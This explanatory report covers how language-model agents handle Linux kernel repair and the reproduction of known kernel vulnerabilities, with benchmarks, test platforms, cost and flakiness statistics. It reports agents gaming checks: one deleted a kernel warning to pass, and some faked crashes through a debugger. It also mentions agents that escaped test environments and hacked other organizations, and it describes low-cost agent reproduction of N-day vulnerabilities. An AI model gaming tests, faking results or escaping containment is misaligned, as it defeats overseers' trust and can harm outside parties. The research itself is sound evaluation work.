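# How well language-model agents handle kernel and systems software

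## Why is kernel work different from application programming?

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It loads when a computer starts, stays in memory until the computer shuts down, and controls the hardware for every other program. It divides processor time and memory among programs, keeps track of files on the disk, and operates network cards, screens and other devices through code called drivers. Researchers in this field study the Linux kernel most, because its source code is public and many systems depend on it. *KGYM* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists cloud servers, desktops and more than three billion active Android devices among the machines that run Linux. GPU kernels, which are small routines that run calculations on graphics processors, are a separate subject.

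Language models now do much of their programming as agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it calls a tool, such as a shell for running commands, reads the output, and uses it to choose the next call. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the prompts and the loop. Agents have made rapid progress at repairing ordinary applications, but Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* that this progress does not readily extend to the kernel. The first reason is where kernel code runs.

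### User space and system calls

A browser, a database and a Python script all run in user space, which is separate from the kernel. The processor enforces this separation by running ordinary programs in a restricted mode, in which they can reach only their own memory and cannot operate devices directly. To read a file, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The processor then switches to its unrestricted mode, kernel code does the work, and control returns to the program. Even a simple program makes many system calls.

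The processor and kernel contain most application bugs. If a text editor tries to write to memory that does not belong to it, the processor blocks the write, the kernel ends the editor, and everything else on the machine carries on. The kernel has very little protection of this kind against its own bugs. Linux is a monolithic kernel, which means its file systems, network code and drivers all share one region of memory and run with full privileges. A stray write by a webcam driver can therefore damage the file system's records. Sometimes the result is a panic, in which the kernel detects a fault it cannot recover from and halts the whole machine. Worse, an attacker can use the fault to take control of the kernel, and with it every program and file on the computer. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also concludes from the monolithic design that a single kernel bug can compromise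 the entire system.

### One bug in both worlds

A hypothetical programmer writes a chat service in Python that keeps a table of open sessions. When a session has been silent for thirty seconds, a timer looks it up in the table and sends a reminder. The programmer forgot that if the user has left by then, the session is no longer in the table. A test that closes a session early fails at once, and Python prints a traceback, which lists the function calls that led to the error, down to the file and line of the failed lookup. The programmer adds a check and reruns the test, which takes a second or two.

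The same mistake could occur in the kernel, in an imaginary network driver written in C. A test program makes three system calls to open a connection, set a timeout on it and close it. Closing the connection releases the memory that held the session, but the timer still has the old address. The kernel soon reuses that memory, say for the file system's list of open files. When the timer goes off, the driver writes a number into that list. Nothing visible happens until some seconds later, when the file system treats the number as an address and the machine crashes. The stack trace, the kernel's nearest equivalent of a traceback, lists file-system functions and may not include any from the network driver. A programmer who suspects the driver anyway must change it, recompile the kernel, boot it, repeat the three calls and wait. If no crash follows, the fix may be right, or the driver may still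 have written to the freed memory without damaging anything important.

A use-after-free error occurs when a program accesses memory after releasing it. Another common error is an out-of-bounds access, which reads or writes beyond the end of a memory object. Python programmers rarely encounter either because the Python runtime manages memory for them, whereas C programmers must manage it themselves.

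The example could also involve a race condition, a bug that appears only when concurrent operations interleave in a particular order. Suppose the programmer changes the driver so that closing a connection first cancels the timer. On a machine with several processor cores, the timer's code may already be running on one core while another core cancels the timer and releases the memory. The old bug can still occur, but only if the two operations overlap within a window of perhaps a few millionths of a second, so a thousand test runs could miss it.

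### How kernel bugs come to light

Kernel developers can test with a checker called KASAN, the Kernel Address Sanitizer, which is compiled into the kernel and could have caught the stray write as it happened. *The Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains how its generic mode works. KASAN sets aside one eighth of the kernel's memory as a "shadow", with one shadow byte for every eight ordinary bytes. Each shadow byte records whether the kernel may access all eight bytes, only the first few, or none. The compiler inserts a check of the shadow before each memory access, and an illegal access produces a report. KASAN also delays the reuse of freed memory, so the timer's write in the invented example would most likely have hit memory still marked as freed. The report would have included stack traces for the bad write, the session's allocation and its release,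 which would have given developers a far better starting point than a crash in the file system.

The sample report on the same page shows how small an error KASAN can catch. A test module requests 123 bytes, receives a 128-byte slot, and writes one byte just past the 123rd. Without KASAN, this write would land in the unused end of the slot and do no visible harm. Report titles such as "use-after-free" are best guesses, however, and the Linux kernel documentation cautions that the actual bug type may differ.

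KASAN detects an error only when something triggers it, so developers rely heavily on fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for failures. The main fuzzer for Linux is Syzkaller. Programs make requests of the kernel through system calls, so each Syzkaller input is a small program that makes a sequence of up to ten calls. A service called Syzbot runs Syzkaller around the clock on many versions of the kernel and posts the crash reports in public. By 2024, according to Mathai and colleagues, developers had fixed more than 5,000 bugs reported by Syzbot, far more than were detected in the two decades before Syzkaller began in 2016. Syzbot still produces hundreds of findings each quarter, according to the programme entry for the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Syzbot BoF* (2025).

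Syzbot tries to attach to each report a program that triggers the crash again, which its developers call a reproducer. Security researchers would call it a proof of concept (PoC), meaning a program or input that triggers a given bug. The three-call program in the example is a PoC. Reproduction means producing a PoC for a known bug, for instance by working from its published fix. An exploit goes further and uses the bug to gain unauthorized access or control. Pu and colleagues describe reproduction as a prerequisite for exploiting known flaws and as useful to defenders, who need to learn which versions are vulnerable and which fixes are urgent. Successful reproduction is therefore some evidence of the ability to attack, but much weaker evidence than a working exploit. KernelCTF, a program in which Google pays researchers for demonstrated exploits of the Linux kernel, provides material for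 studying both.

### What the standard coding test takes for granted

SWE-bench is the best-known test of programming agents, and many others have copied its format. The agent receives the code repository of a real project and a plain-English description of a problem or a wanted feature, then edits the code. The attempt succeeds if the edited code passes a set of tests that the agent has not seen. In the Python half of the example, the description would be a complaint such as "the chat service fails when a user leaves early", and the hidden test would close a session early.

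Mathai and colleagues adapted this format to the kernel. The agent receives the Linux source at a certain revision, a crash report and the input that causes the crash, and must change the code so that the input no longer causes one. It gets no plain-English description of what the code should do. This leaves room for bad solutions, such as deleting the timeout feature from the imaginary driver, which would stop the crash. Researchers therefore use two measures. The crash resolution rate is the share of bugs for which the patch stops the recorded crash. The equivalent patch rate is the share for which the patch also matches the developer's own fix in structure and logic. The second measure can reject good patches, since a bug can have more than one good fix, so an agent's usefulness will often lie between the two rates.

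An agent may well have seen a fix during training if the fix dates from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. SWE-bench has this problem too. The kernel adds another problem, because its code changes so fast that what a model learned about it becomes outdated. For one release, Linux 6.3, Mathai and colleagues count about 2,000 contributors, who added 644,000 lines and deleted 513,000.

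### The size of the codebase

Published figures for the size of Linux differ by a factor of two. Mathai and colleagues (2024) and Huang and colleagues (2026) both give more than 20 million lines, without specifying what they count. Press reports from 2026 give twice that, such as the over 40 million lines in the September Tom's Hardware article *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. For *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the technology writer sk ran several counting tools on the same source code, the first test version of Linux 7.2 from June 2026, and the results explain most of the difference.

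| What the count includes | Lines in Linux 7.2-rc1 |
|---|---|
| Every line of every file | 43.2 million |
| Source files, with comments and blank lines | 42.6 million |
| Source files, code only | 32.4 million |
| C files, code only (without header files) | 19.6 million |

The press figure of 40 million lines includes comments, blank lines and documentation. The research papers' figure of 20 million is close to the C code alone. It may also be an old total, since the whole tree in 2015 was about half its early-2025 size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025). The newest count is 41.6 million lines, which the news site Phoronix found just before the first test version of Linux 7.4, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). This looks like a decrease because Phoronix used a tool that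 by default skips some two million lines of hardware descriptions. With the same tool, sk counted 40.4 million lines for Linux 7.2, so the kernel grew by more than a million lines between the two versions.

No model can read the kernel's 30 million lines of code at once, so an agent has to search them. Most of that code is irrelevant to any given bug. The drivers for AMD's graphics chips alone take up about 6.35 million lines. In the 279 bugs that Mathai and colleagues collected, the developer's fix changed only 14 lines on average and usually stayed within a single file. Finding the files and functions that need to change is called localization, and in a codebase like this it can be harder than writing the fix.

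### Configuration, concurrency and hardware

The kernel a machine runs depends on its build configuration as well as its source code. Before compiling, a developer sets options in a configuration file that determine which drivers and features are included. One option is KASAN, which detects memory errors. A kernel built without a particular driver cannot have that driver's bugs, and a kernel built with the driver but without KASAN may have a memory bug that goes unnoticed. For this reason, Google's instructions for reporting Syzkaller's findings ask for the exact revision and configuration, and warn that a badly configured kernel can produce false reports.

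Concurrency makes tests less reliable in kernel work. SWE-bench depends on tests that keep failing until someone changes the code, but kernel crashes are often harder to repeat. Pu and colleagues note that most kernel bugs take several system calls to trigger, because the kernel carries so much state from one call to the next, and that many involve races. Syzbot frequently fails to build a reproducer for a crash it has just observed. Google's documentation attributes some of these failures to subtle races and others to conditions that built up in the kernel over a long run, or to coincidence. The absence of a crash after an agent's patch is therefore weaker evidence that the patch works than a passing test in Python would be.

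Kernel code also depends on the hardware. Parts of Linux are in assembly language, which differs between processor families, and a driver has to follow the rules of a physical device that the agent usually does not have. Checking tools can depend on the hardware too. One of KASAN's three modes uses a memory-tagging feature of the processor and works only on 64-bit ARM chips.

### Slow feedback and poor observability

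Agents owe much of their success with applications to quick trial and error. They edit, run the tests, read the error and edit again. Huang and colleagues report that compiling and testing a single kernel patch can take at least 30 minutes. At that pace, ten attempts in a row would take at least five hours, compared with less than a minute for a Python programmer.

Kernel crash reports are often hard to read. Those in the collection of Mathai and colleagues average 84 lines and run to as many as 624, and the kernel's full log can have hundreds of thousands. The report may also point to the wrong place, as in the example. The Linux Plumbers Conference talk *Making syzbot reports more developer friendly* (2022) gives a rough measure of how often this happens. For bugs with a known fix, syzbot's developers used the crash report to guess which file was at fault, then looked up the developers'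 mailing list responsible for that file. The guess led to at least one of the right lists in about 75% of cases. Each list covers a whole area of the kernel, so in the other quarter of cases the guess was not even in the right area.

A crashed kernel cannot be relied on to save its own error messages, because saving files is one of the kernel's jobs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Bug hunting* describes ways to work around this, such as running a cable to a second computer and capturing the output there, or recovering the log from the crashed kernel's memory. Researchers who test agents get a similar effect by running the kernel in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose output can still be read from outside after the kernel crashes.

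## How are agents tested on a running kernel?

Mathai and colleagues (2024) built kGym, a platform that automatically tests repairs to Linux in virtual machines. A test takes about half an hour from source code to verdict.

### One test, step by step

The test starts from a particular commit, or revision of the source code. kGym uses the commit just before the developer's fix, so that the agent and the developer work on the same code. It doesn't use the commit on which Syzbot saw the crash, because developers often write their fix for a version thousands of commits later, and the right repair for the old code may look quite different. Mathai and colleagues included a bug only if its trigger program crashed the kernel at both commits and no longer did so with the developer's fix in place.

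kGym then applies the build configuration stored with the bug. A wrong setting here can hide a bug completely. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, describe a flaw that a program can reach only if the kernel includes a certain kind of debugging information. Without that information a correct trigger does nothing. With it, a badly written trigger also does nothing, and the agent has to work out which of the two is at fault. Their system, ReproCue, divides the work between an agent that configures, builds and boots the kernel and another that writes the trigger. When an attempt fails, ReproCue draws on records of earlier reproductions in the same part of the kernel to decide which step to go back to.

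Fixing the kernel configuration in advance makes results easier to compare, but it can prevent the agent from reproducing a bug. Pu and colleagues used Syzbot's configuration for every kernel when they tested K-Repro, their agent system for reproducing known vulnerabilities. They later examined 13 vulnerabilities that K-Repro had never reproduced and traced three of the failures to the environment, for instance to differences in configuration, so those three reflect the test setup more than the agent's ability.

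The next step is to compile the kernel. kGym keeps a local copy of the Linux repository because downloading one takes 10 to 20 minutes. It applies the agent's patch, adds small changes that allow current compilers to build old kernels, and compiles about 50,000 files, which took 15 to 20 minutes on the machines that Mathai and colleagues used. It then puts the new kernel on a disk image with a small Linux system that supplies the ordinary programs. Old kernels sometimes fail at this stage. Pu and colleagues tried to rebuild 100 Syzbot bugs from an earlier study and dropped 15 because the virtual machine's image would not build or boot.

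kGym boots the image on a rented machine in Google's cloud. Syzbot does its own fuzzing there, so a similar machine gives the best chance of seeing the same crash. K-Repro uses the emulator QEMU and starts each virtual machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its memory, so that every attempt begins in exactly the same state. A clean start matters because memory corruption can outlast the program that caused it, and a leftover fault might crash the kernel during the next attempt. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Linux, with a temporary layer over the disk that absorbs each attempt's changes. Its tests of the Windows kernel need two virtual machines, one to run the kernel and one to observe it through a debugger. Test environments have to contain the agent as well as the kernel, and they sometimes fail: in July 2026, as Fortune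 (2026) reported, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organizations.

Once the kernel is up, kGym runs the trigger program and watches the virtual machine's serial port, a text channel that carries the kernel's last messages out before the machine goes down. The patch fails if the log shows a crash, and kGym counts the bug as resolved if ten minutes pass without one. Bad patches usually crash the kernel within a couple of minutes, so success takes longer to confirm than failure. The whole cycle takes between 17 and 30 minutes.

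A scheduler spreads these jobs over many machines. With ten machines, Mathai and colleagues could build and test 720 kernels a day, or one every 20 minutes per machine. Their first study used more than 17,000 such jobs.

### Faster builds and a single command

kGym compiled the entire kernel again for every patch, even if the patch changed one line. Its successor avoids this. Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KAGENT*, call the new version kGym++, and Huang and colleagues call it kGymSuite. For each bug it stores a copy of the kernel with every file already compiled, and when a patch arrives it recompiles only the files that have changed. On a machine with eight virtual processors this cut the build from 19 minutes to under three. On a machine with 88 the saving was smaller, from 240 seconds to 135, because a large machine was already quick. A cheap machine with the stored copy therefore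 builds a kernel faster than an expensive one without it.

kGymSuite can also check whether a patch compiles before attempting a full build. It compiles the changed files alone, which takes two or three seconds, and skips the linking step that joins all the compiled files into one kernel. Strictly speaking, a patch could pass this check and still fail to link, but Mathai and colleagues (2026) never saw that happen.

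Another addition records which functions the kernel called before it crashed. The full record can reach about 100,000 entries, too many for a model to read. kGymSuite keeps only the calls made by the thread that crashed, finds where they match the stack trace, and extends the selection in both directions until the calls begin to repeat or it reaches 200 functions. The result averages 12 entries. For one memory leak in a video driver, it included the function that needed fixing, which was missing from the stack trace. The recording worked for 255 of the 279 bugs in the 2024 collection. The other 24 failed because of misconfigured crash dumps or disk images that did not support it.

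Even with these tools, each research group still had to connect its own agent to the kernel, so a difference between two agents' scores could come from their setups. Huang and colleagues built kEnv to give every agent the same setup. For each bug, kEnv prepares a container, an isolated package of files and programs, that holds the Linux source at the right commit, the crash report, the trigger and a command called `run_kernel`. The researchers then install an agent in the container and let it work on its own.

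Inside the container the agent searches and edits the source through a shell, as it would in any other repository. It does not have to compile or boot anything itself. When it wants to test an edit it types `run_kernel`, and a script collects its changes, sends them to kGymSuite and waits for one of three answers:

- the crash is resolved
- the crash still occurs, with the new stack trace attached
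- the patch does not compile

When the agent finishes, kEnv saves the final patch, the run's time and cost, and a record of everything the agent did. kEnv works with any agent that can use a shell. Huang and colleagues ran three scaffolds built for general software work, mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands, without adapting them to the kernel.

### The price of feedback

Huang and colleagues measured how much time and money `run_kernel` takes. They used Live-kBench, a collection of 534 bugs that Syzbot reported between April 2024 and December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, running in mini-SWE-agent, made ten attempts at each bug.

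| Average over 5,340 attempts | |
|---|---|
| One `run_kernel` call, patch compiles | 20.0 minutes |
| One `run_kernel` call, patch does not compile | 2.0 minutes |
| `run_kernel` calls per attempt | 1.8 |
| Total kernel time per attempt | 33.1 minutes |
| Model calls per attempt | 34 |
| Total model time per attempt | 4.7 minutes |

The agent spent about seven times as long waiting for a kernel as the model spent working. Judging by the averages, only about 7% of the calls were for patches that did not compile, so most of the waiting was for real tests.

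A faster compiler would only partly help, because about half the wait is the test itself, which a researcher cannot shorten without giving the bug less time to appear. In Huang and colleagues' cost breakdown, an average job occupies a building machine for 545 seconds and a testing machine for 576, which together make up almost the whole length of an average call.

The cost is modest. Huang and colleagues put the price of a kernel job at $0.28, which comes to about 50 cents per attempt. Model use can cost much more. They limited some of their experiments to $5.60 per bug because 95% of bugs had cost no more than about that without a limit. Time is the bigger constraint. The 5,340 attempts needed about 2,950 hours of kernel jobs, which would have taken four months if run one after another.

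An agent that tests its work fewer than two times per attempt has to rely mostly on reading the code. The feedback still helps, since agents with `run_kernel` stop considerably more crashes than agents without it, but their patches match the developers' fixes no more often.

### Bugs that crash only some of the time

Many of the bugs do not appear every time their trigger programs run, so Mathai and colleagues (2024) enabled kGym to run the same trigger on several virtual machines at once. DAPLab's *kBench & kGym* (2024), a short description of the benchmark by the Columbia University lab, calls the trigger programs deterministic, but the research papers contradict this.

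Live-kBench repeats its tests because a kernel bug may not cause a crash on every run. Huang and colleagues run the trigger for each new bug five times and exclude the bug if the kernel never crashes. To judge a finished patch, they run the trigger 25 times and fail the patch if the kernel crashes even once. The `run_kernel` command uses only five runs, to shorten the agent's wait.

The protection from repeated runs depends on how often the bug appears. If it crashes the kernel with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no crash in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A patched kernel that still crashes in 10% of runs passes 25 runs with probability 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, and passes five runs with probability 59%. To enter the benchmark, a bug must cause at least one crash in five attempts. A bug that appears in 20% of runs does so with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about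 67%, so the benchmark excludes about a third of such bugs before any agent is tested on them.

| Chance of a crash in one run | Bug enters the benchmark | Useless patch passes `run_kernel` (5 runs) | Useless patch passes the final check (25 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 67% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 41% | 59% | 7% |
| 5% | 23% | 77% | 28% |
| 1% | 5% | 95% | 78% |

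The admission filter keeps bugs that rarely appear from inflating the scores. Without it, a patch that only added a blank line would pass as a fix for 78% of bugs that appear in 1% of runs. Increasing the number of runs is not a practical alternative, since it would take about 260 runs to lower that figure to 7%.

The filter leaves fewer race conditions in the benchmark, because many of them appear in only a small share of runs. Some are already lost at the Syzbot stage, because a bug without a working trigger cannot enter the benchmark. A high score on Live-kBench is therefore mainly evidence of how well an agent handles bugs that crash fairly reliably. The 100 KernelCTF vulnerabilities that Pu and colleagues collected give some sign of how much this leaves out. Many of them involve complex races, and only three overlap with bugs that Syzbot can find.

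Some bugs are also lost at this stage for reasons other than chance. Mathai and colleagues (2026) gathered 42 open Syzbot bugs with valid triggers from the spring of 2025, and kGymSuite reproduced 30 of them. They do not break down the reasons for the other 12 failures, which could include incompatible software as well as bad luck.

Huang and colleagues also checked how many bad patches the extra runs catch. Of their 5,340 patches, 90 survived the first five runs and then crashed in the next five. The following three batches of five exposed another 81, 63 and 51. In all, 285 patches, or about 5%, would have counted as successes after five runs but failed by the 25th. They estimate that another 25 runs would change the crash resolution rate by at most two or three percentage points. They stopped at 25 because of limited computing capacity, as the full check already required up to 133,500 runs.

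That leaves a small error in measuring how an agent does across hundreds of bugs. But 25 runs without a crash are less reassuring to a developer deciding whether to accept one patch, because at the usual 95% confidence level, the kernel could still crash in up to 11% of runs.

These figures are probably too favourable because they assume that the runs are independent. A faulty patch might crash 20% of the time on one type of server and never on another. If each job is assigned to one type at random and stays there for all 25 runs, the average crash rate is still 10%, but the patch passes about half the time instead of 7%, because repeating the test on a server where it never crashes can't reveal the fault. Repeated runs can miss a fault in the same way if the kernel has the wrong configuration or too few processor cores. In such cases, varying the machines between runs would catch more faulty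 patches than adding runs on the same machine.

### When a crash gives the wrong answer

Repair tests count a crash as a failure, which can wrongly reject a good patch. Huang and colleagues looked at the 52 bugs that Gemini 3 Pro had not solved in ten attempts and found two common patterns. In some cases the agent had fixed only part of the problem. In others it had fixed the bug, but the trigger program then ran further and hit a different bug already in the kernel. Mathai and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with their newer bugs, because an incompatibility between Syzkaller and the latest kernels caused unrelated crashes even after a successful repair.

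A run that produces no crash report can be just as misleading. Kernel developers place warnings in the code to report states they believe should never occur, and Syzbot treats these reports as crashes. For one such bug, the agent in *KAGENT* deleted the warning. The report disappeared and the patch passed, whereas the developer's fix had added the missing case the warning was meant to catch. Mathai and colleagues (2024) suggest running Linux's existing test suites after the trigger, to check that the rest of the kernel still works. This would catch some patches that disable a feature, but probably not the deletion of a warning, because that leaves normal behaviour unchanged.

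In reproduction tests, a crash means success rather than failure. K-Repro's automatic check looks for a finished PoC, a written report and a kernel crash in the log. It accepts any kernel crash, because one bug can crash the kernel in several ways and a program cannot easily tell whether two crashes have the same cause. The PoC runs in user space and loads no code into the kernel, so if it crashes the kernel, it must have triggered a bug, though perhaps not the right one. Pu and colleagues therefore checked the logs and the agent's actions by hand for every success of their stronger model in the main experiment, to confirm that the crash happened at the intended place.

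Pu and colleagues also found four runs in which the agent had faked the crash. K-Repro gives its agent a debugger, a tool for inspecting and controlling a program while it runs, and the agents had used it to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions directly. An ordinary user-space program can do neither, so these crashes did not show that a vulnerability existed. Pu and colleagues marked all four runs as failures and added rules to their automatic check to catch fake crashes of this kind in other runs. Removing the debugger would be simpler, and in a separate experiment doing so lowered the success rate by at most one percentage point.

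ReproCue applies a stricter standard by requiring the crash to match the bug in the report. Wu and colleagues tested it on two sets of known bugs, and its precision, the share of its PoCs that were correct, was 100% on one and 89.5% on the other. The error rate on the second set, about one PoC in ten, indicates how far a count of unmatched crashes might overstate an agent's success, although the rate for another agent could be quite different.

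A correct PoC can also fail to produce a crash, because a test registers only what the kernel's checkers can detect. If a stray write lands in another object that is in use, KASAN treats the access as valid and reports nothing. KASAN also isn't designed to catch several other kinds of bug. One bug in the 2024 collection is in the driver for a USB television receiver, which reserves 2,048 bytes and never releases them. Every access to that memory is legal, so finding the leak requires a different detector. An arithmetic error in the driver for Wacom drawing tablets also required a different detector. Syzbot caught it with UBSAN, which checks for operations the C language leaves undefined.

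These gaps matter little for K-Repro, since all but two of its 100 KernelCTF vulnerabilities involve out-of-bounds accesses, use-after-free errors or memory released twice. They would matter a great deal in a test of permission bugs. If a missing check lets a user read someone else's files, the kernel keeps running normally, and a test that waits for a crash will record a failure even when the agent has found the right input.

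## How often can agents reproduce a known kernel vulnerability?

In a test that Pu and colleagues published in February 2026, an agent reproduced 56 of 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities. It had one attempt at each, worked only from the developers' fix, and cost about four dollars per vulnerability. Earlier evidence had suggested a much lower success rate.

### Low expectations

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year competition in which DARPA, the American defence research agency, asked teams to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. For the semifinal in August 2024, the organisers planted vulnerabilities in five projects: the Linux kernel, two other C programs and two Java programs. According to AIxCC's official figures, the teams' systems together found 22 and patched 15. lkmidas (2025), a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, writes in *Two-year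 Recap* that 59 were planted and recalls that it was the only team to find a bug in the kernel.

The organisers then dropped the kernel from the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists the 24 projects used in the final's scored challenges. The largest was the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million lines of code, and the slowest build took about eight minutes.

A post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024) attributed the poor results on the kernel to its size. But the semifinal was harder than reproduction because teams had to find bugs without a description. lkmidas recalls that they had about four hours per project and budgets hundreds of times smaller than in the final. The one success is also weak evidence about language models, because 42-b3yond-6ug's system looked for bugs with fuzzers, including Syzkaller, and used a language model to write patches.

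Sapia and Böhme (2026), in *Scaling Security Testing by Addressing the Reachability Gap*, asked an agent built on GPT-4 to make a program execute a chosen function, which is necessary to trigger a bug in that function. They chose five complex functions in each of five programs and allowed $10 per attempt. The agent reached 13 of the 20 functions in four user-space servers, but only one of the five in the kernel's Btrfs file system driver.

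Sapia and Böhme attribute the four kernel failures to the code's inherent complexity. Five functions are too few to settle that, and the agent also reached just one of five functions in Janus, a user-space server for video calls. The agent used GPT-4, which was an old model by the time the results appeared. When its first plan failed, the agent often repeated nearly the same steps until the money ran out.

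### From a patch to a crash

K-Repro, the system that Pu and colleagues built, takes only the commit that fixed the vulnerability as input. An attacker can get that commit too, because developers publish fixes in the main Linux source first. A fix often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, to reach the versions of the kernel that Ubuntu, Android and others maintain for their users. Until then, anyone can use the fix to work out what is wrong with the kernels that people are still running. Security researchers call a vulnerability that is already public an N-day.

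An ordinary script, with no language model involved, builds the kernel as it stood one commit before the fix. The agent then gets the fix and four kinds of tools:

- **Code browsing:** the agent can look up where the source defines or uses a name, and read selected lines without loading whole files.
- **Virtual machine management:** it can start and restart the machine, and can compile a C program and copy it there in one step.
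- **Interaction:** it can type commands at the machine's console and read the output, including the kernel's own messages.
- **Debugging:** it can pause the kernel at a chosen point in the code and inspect its memory.

The agent's instructions were to study the code before running anything, form a hypothesis about the bug, revise it when evidence contradicted it, and keep going until it had a crash. The agent had no internet access, so it could not search for someone else's proof of concept. Pu and colleagues allowed ten hours per attempt and set no spending limit.

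The tests covered two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max with extra-high reasoning and GPT-5.1 Codex with medium reasoning. Codex Max made about 130 tool calls per case, including about 55 at the virtual machine's console, 40 in the source code and 24 in the debugger. It compiled and uploaded a proof of concept 7.4 times on average, and only six of its 56 successes came on the first upload.

Trial and error works reasonably well for reproducing a bug, though it is slow for kernel repair. Instead of changing the kernel, the agent changes a small C program, which it can compile and run at once.

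### Results on 100 vulnerabilities

Pu and colleagues began with all 116 KernelCTF cases released before 24 November 2025. They kept the 100 whose fix was in the main Linux source and whose vulnerable kernel would boot in their virtual machine. Researchers had already demonstrated exploits for all 100. Networking accounts for 84 of the 100 cases, with 50 in general networking code and 34 in the packet filter, the part of the kernel that implements firewalls.

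| | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, extra-high | GPT-5.1 Codex, medium |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 56 of 100 | 47 of 100 |
| Average cost per case | $4.02 | $4.66 |
| Average cost of a success | $2.49 | $2.57 |
| Average cost of a failure | $5.96 | $6.52 |
| Average time per case | 19.3 minutes | 33.8 minutes |
| Average time of a success | 11.9 minutes | 18.7 minutes |
| Average time of a failure | 28.8 minutes | 47.2 minutes |

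Nobody can tell in advance which attempts will fail, so the cost of each success should include the money spent on failures. The total cost divided by the number of reproduced vulnerabilities is about $7 for Codex Max and $10 for Codex.

The ten-hour limit was far longer than the agents needed. Codex Max finished all its successful runs within 34 minutes. A one-hour limit would have eliminated only two successes, both by Codex, and would have cut short some failed runs that lasted nearly five hours.

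The score depends partly on luck. When Pu and colleagues ran Codex Max on all 100 cases again, it reproduced 52, four fewer than the first time. 45 cases succeeded in both runs, 11 only in the first and seven only in the second, so the outcome changed in 18 cases. Codex Max's nine-point lead over Codex might therefore be partly chance.

Together, the first two runs succeeded on 63 cases. Pu and colleagues then repeated only the 37 that had failed twice. The third run added one success, for a total of 64, and later runs added none.

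Repeated runs reproduced far fewer cases than they would have if every case were equally hard. With about a 54% chance of success on each case in any run, two runs would have covered 79 cases and three about 90. The real total was lower because the agent could reproduce some cases nearly every time and others hardly ever. One repeat is probably worth paying for, since retrying the first run's 44 failures would have cost around $260 at that run's prices and added seven successes. Further attempts of the same kind are mostly wasted.

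### Taking away tools and information

To find out what the agent relied on, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with one thing missing at a time.

| Cases reproduced, out of 100 | Codex Max | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, first run | 56 | 47 |
| Without the debugger | 55 | 47 |
| Simpler prompt | 50 | 46 |
| Without special command-line utilities | 46 | 50 |
| Without the commit message | 39 | 36 |

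The debugger's tiny effect is surprising, given that human researchers depend on one for this work. Codex Max did set breakpoints, places in the code where the kernel should pause, in 62 cases, and the kernel reached at least one of them in 59. But when Pu and colleagues read ten successful runs, they found that the agent mostly used the debugger to confirm conclusions it had already reached, and seldom changed its PoC as a result. Sapia and Böhme noticed that their GPT-4 agent also did little with a debugger except check whether execution had reached a function.

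Codex Max set a breakpoint in 29 of the 44 failed cases, and the kernel reached it in all 29. Getting the kernel to run a particular piece of code, which the GPT-4 agent failed to do in Btrfs, was therefore not the usual obstacle, although Codex Max may have set its breakpoints in the wrong place.

With a simpler prompt that left out the advice about studying the code and testing hypotheses, the agent browsed less source code and used the debugger mainly after running into problems. Among Codex Max's successful runs, the number that used breakpoints fell from 33 to five. The success rates fell by six percentage points and one, and neither drop is statistically significant.

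The command-line utilities are ordinary programs for configuring parts of the kernel, such as its firewall rules. More than half of Codex Max's successful PoCs used them. Without them, the agents wrote C programs that made the necessary system calls directly. In one case, the agent had first sent the kernel a badly formed request, didn't notice why it failed, and used a utility instead. Without the utility, it read the kernel code that handles such requests, found its mistake and reproduced the bug.

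Pu and colleagues conclude that success may not depend on these utilities. That is fair for Codex, which did slightly better without them, but less certain for Codex Max, which fell from 56 successes to 46 in 100 cases. The fall is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about four points to a loss of 24, so the test was too small to rule out a real loss.

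Removing the commit message had a much clearer effect. Linux developers attach a message to every change, and it often explains what was wrong. When Pu and colleagues hid the messages but left the code changes in place, Codex Max's successes fell from 56 to 39. It lost 23 cases it had reproduced before and gained six it had not. If the messages made no difference, losses and gains should be about equally common, and a split this uneven would occur by chance in only about two of every thousand experiments. Running the same system twice had produced 11 losses and seven gains, a difference that chance could easily explain.

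How much a message helps depends on what the developer put in it. Pu and colleagues sorted all 100 by hand.

| Content of the commit message | Cases | Codex Max with message | Change without message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a bug that anyone could trigger | 13 | 46% | none |
| Acknowledges such a bug but gives no steps | 79 | 56% | −19 points |
| Gives concrete steps | 8 | 75% | −25 points |

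Most of the lost successes came from the middle group, so the agent was not simply following instructions. A sentence or two about the nature of the fault was often enough for it to succeed. Some attackers will not have even that, because phone manufacturers may release their kernel changes without messages. The 39% rate suggests that missing messages would slow these attackers down but not stop them.

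### Did the models remember the answers?

KernelCTF eventually publishes the exploit code and a technical write-up for many of its cases. A model trained on them could reproduce a bug from memory, and its score would then be weak evidence of how well it handles new vulnerabilities.

Both models have a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024. Developers submitted 58 of the fixes before that date and 42 after it. Codex Max reproduced 34 of the earlier cases (58.6%) and 22 of the later ones (52.4%). Codex reproduced 48.3% and 45.2%, respectively. Neither model's difference is statistically significant. The two groups also seem similar in difficulty, since race conditions make up 24% of each.

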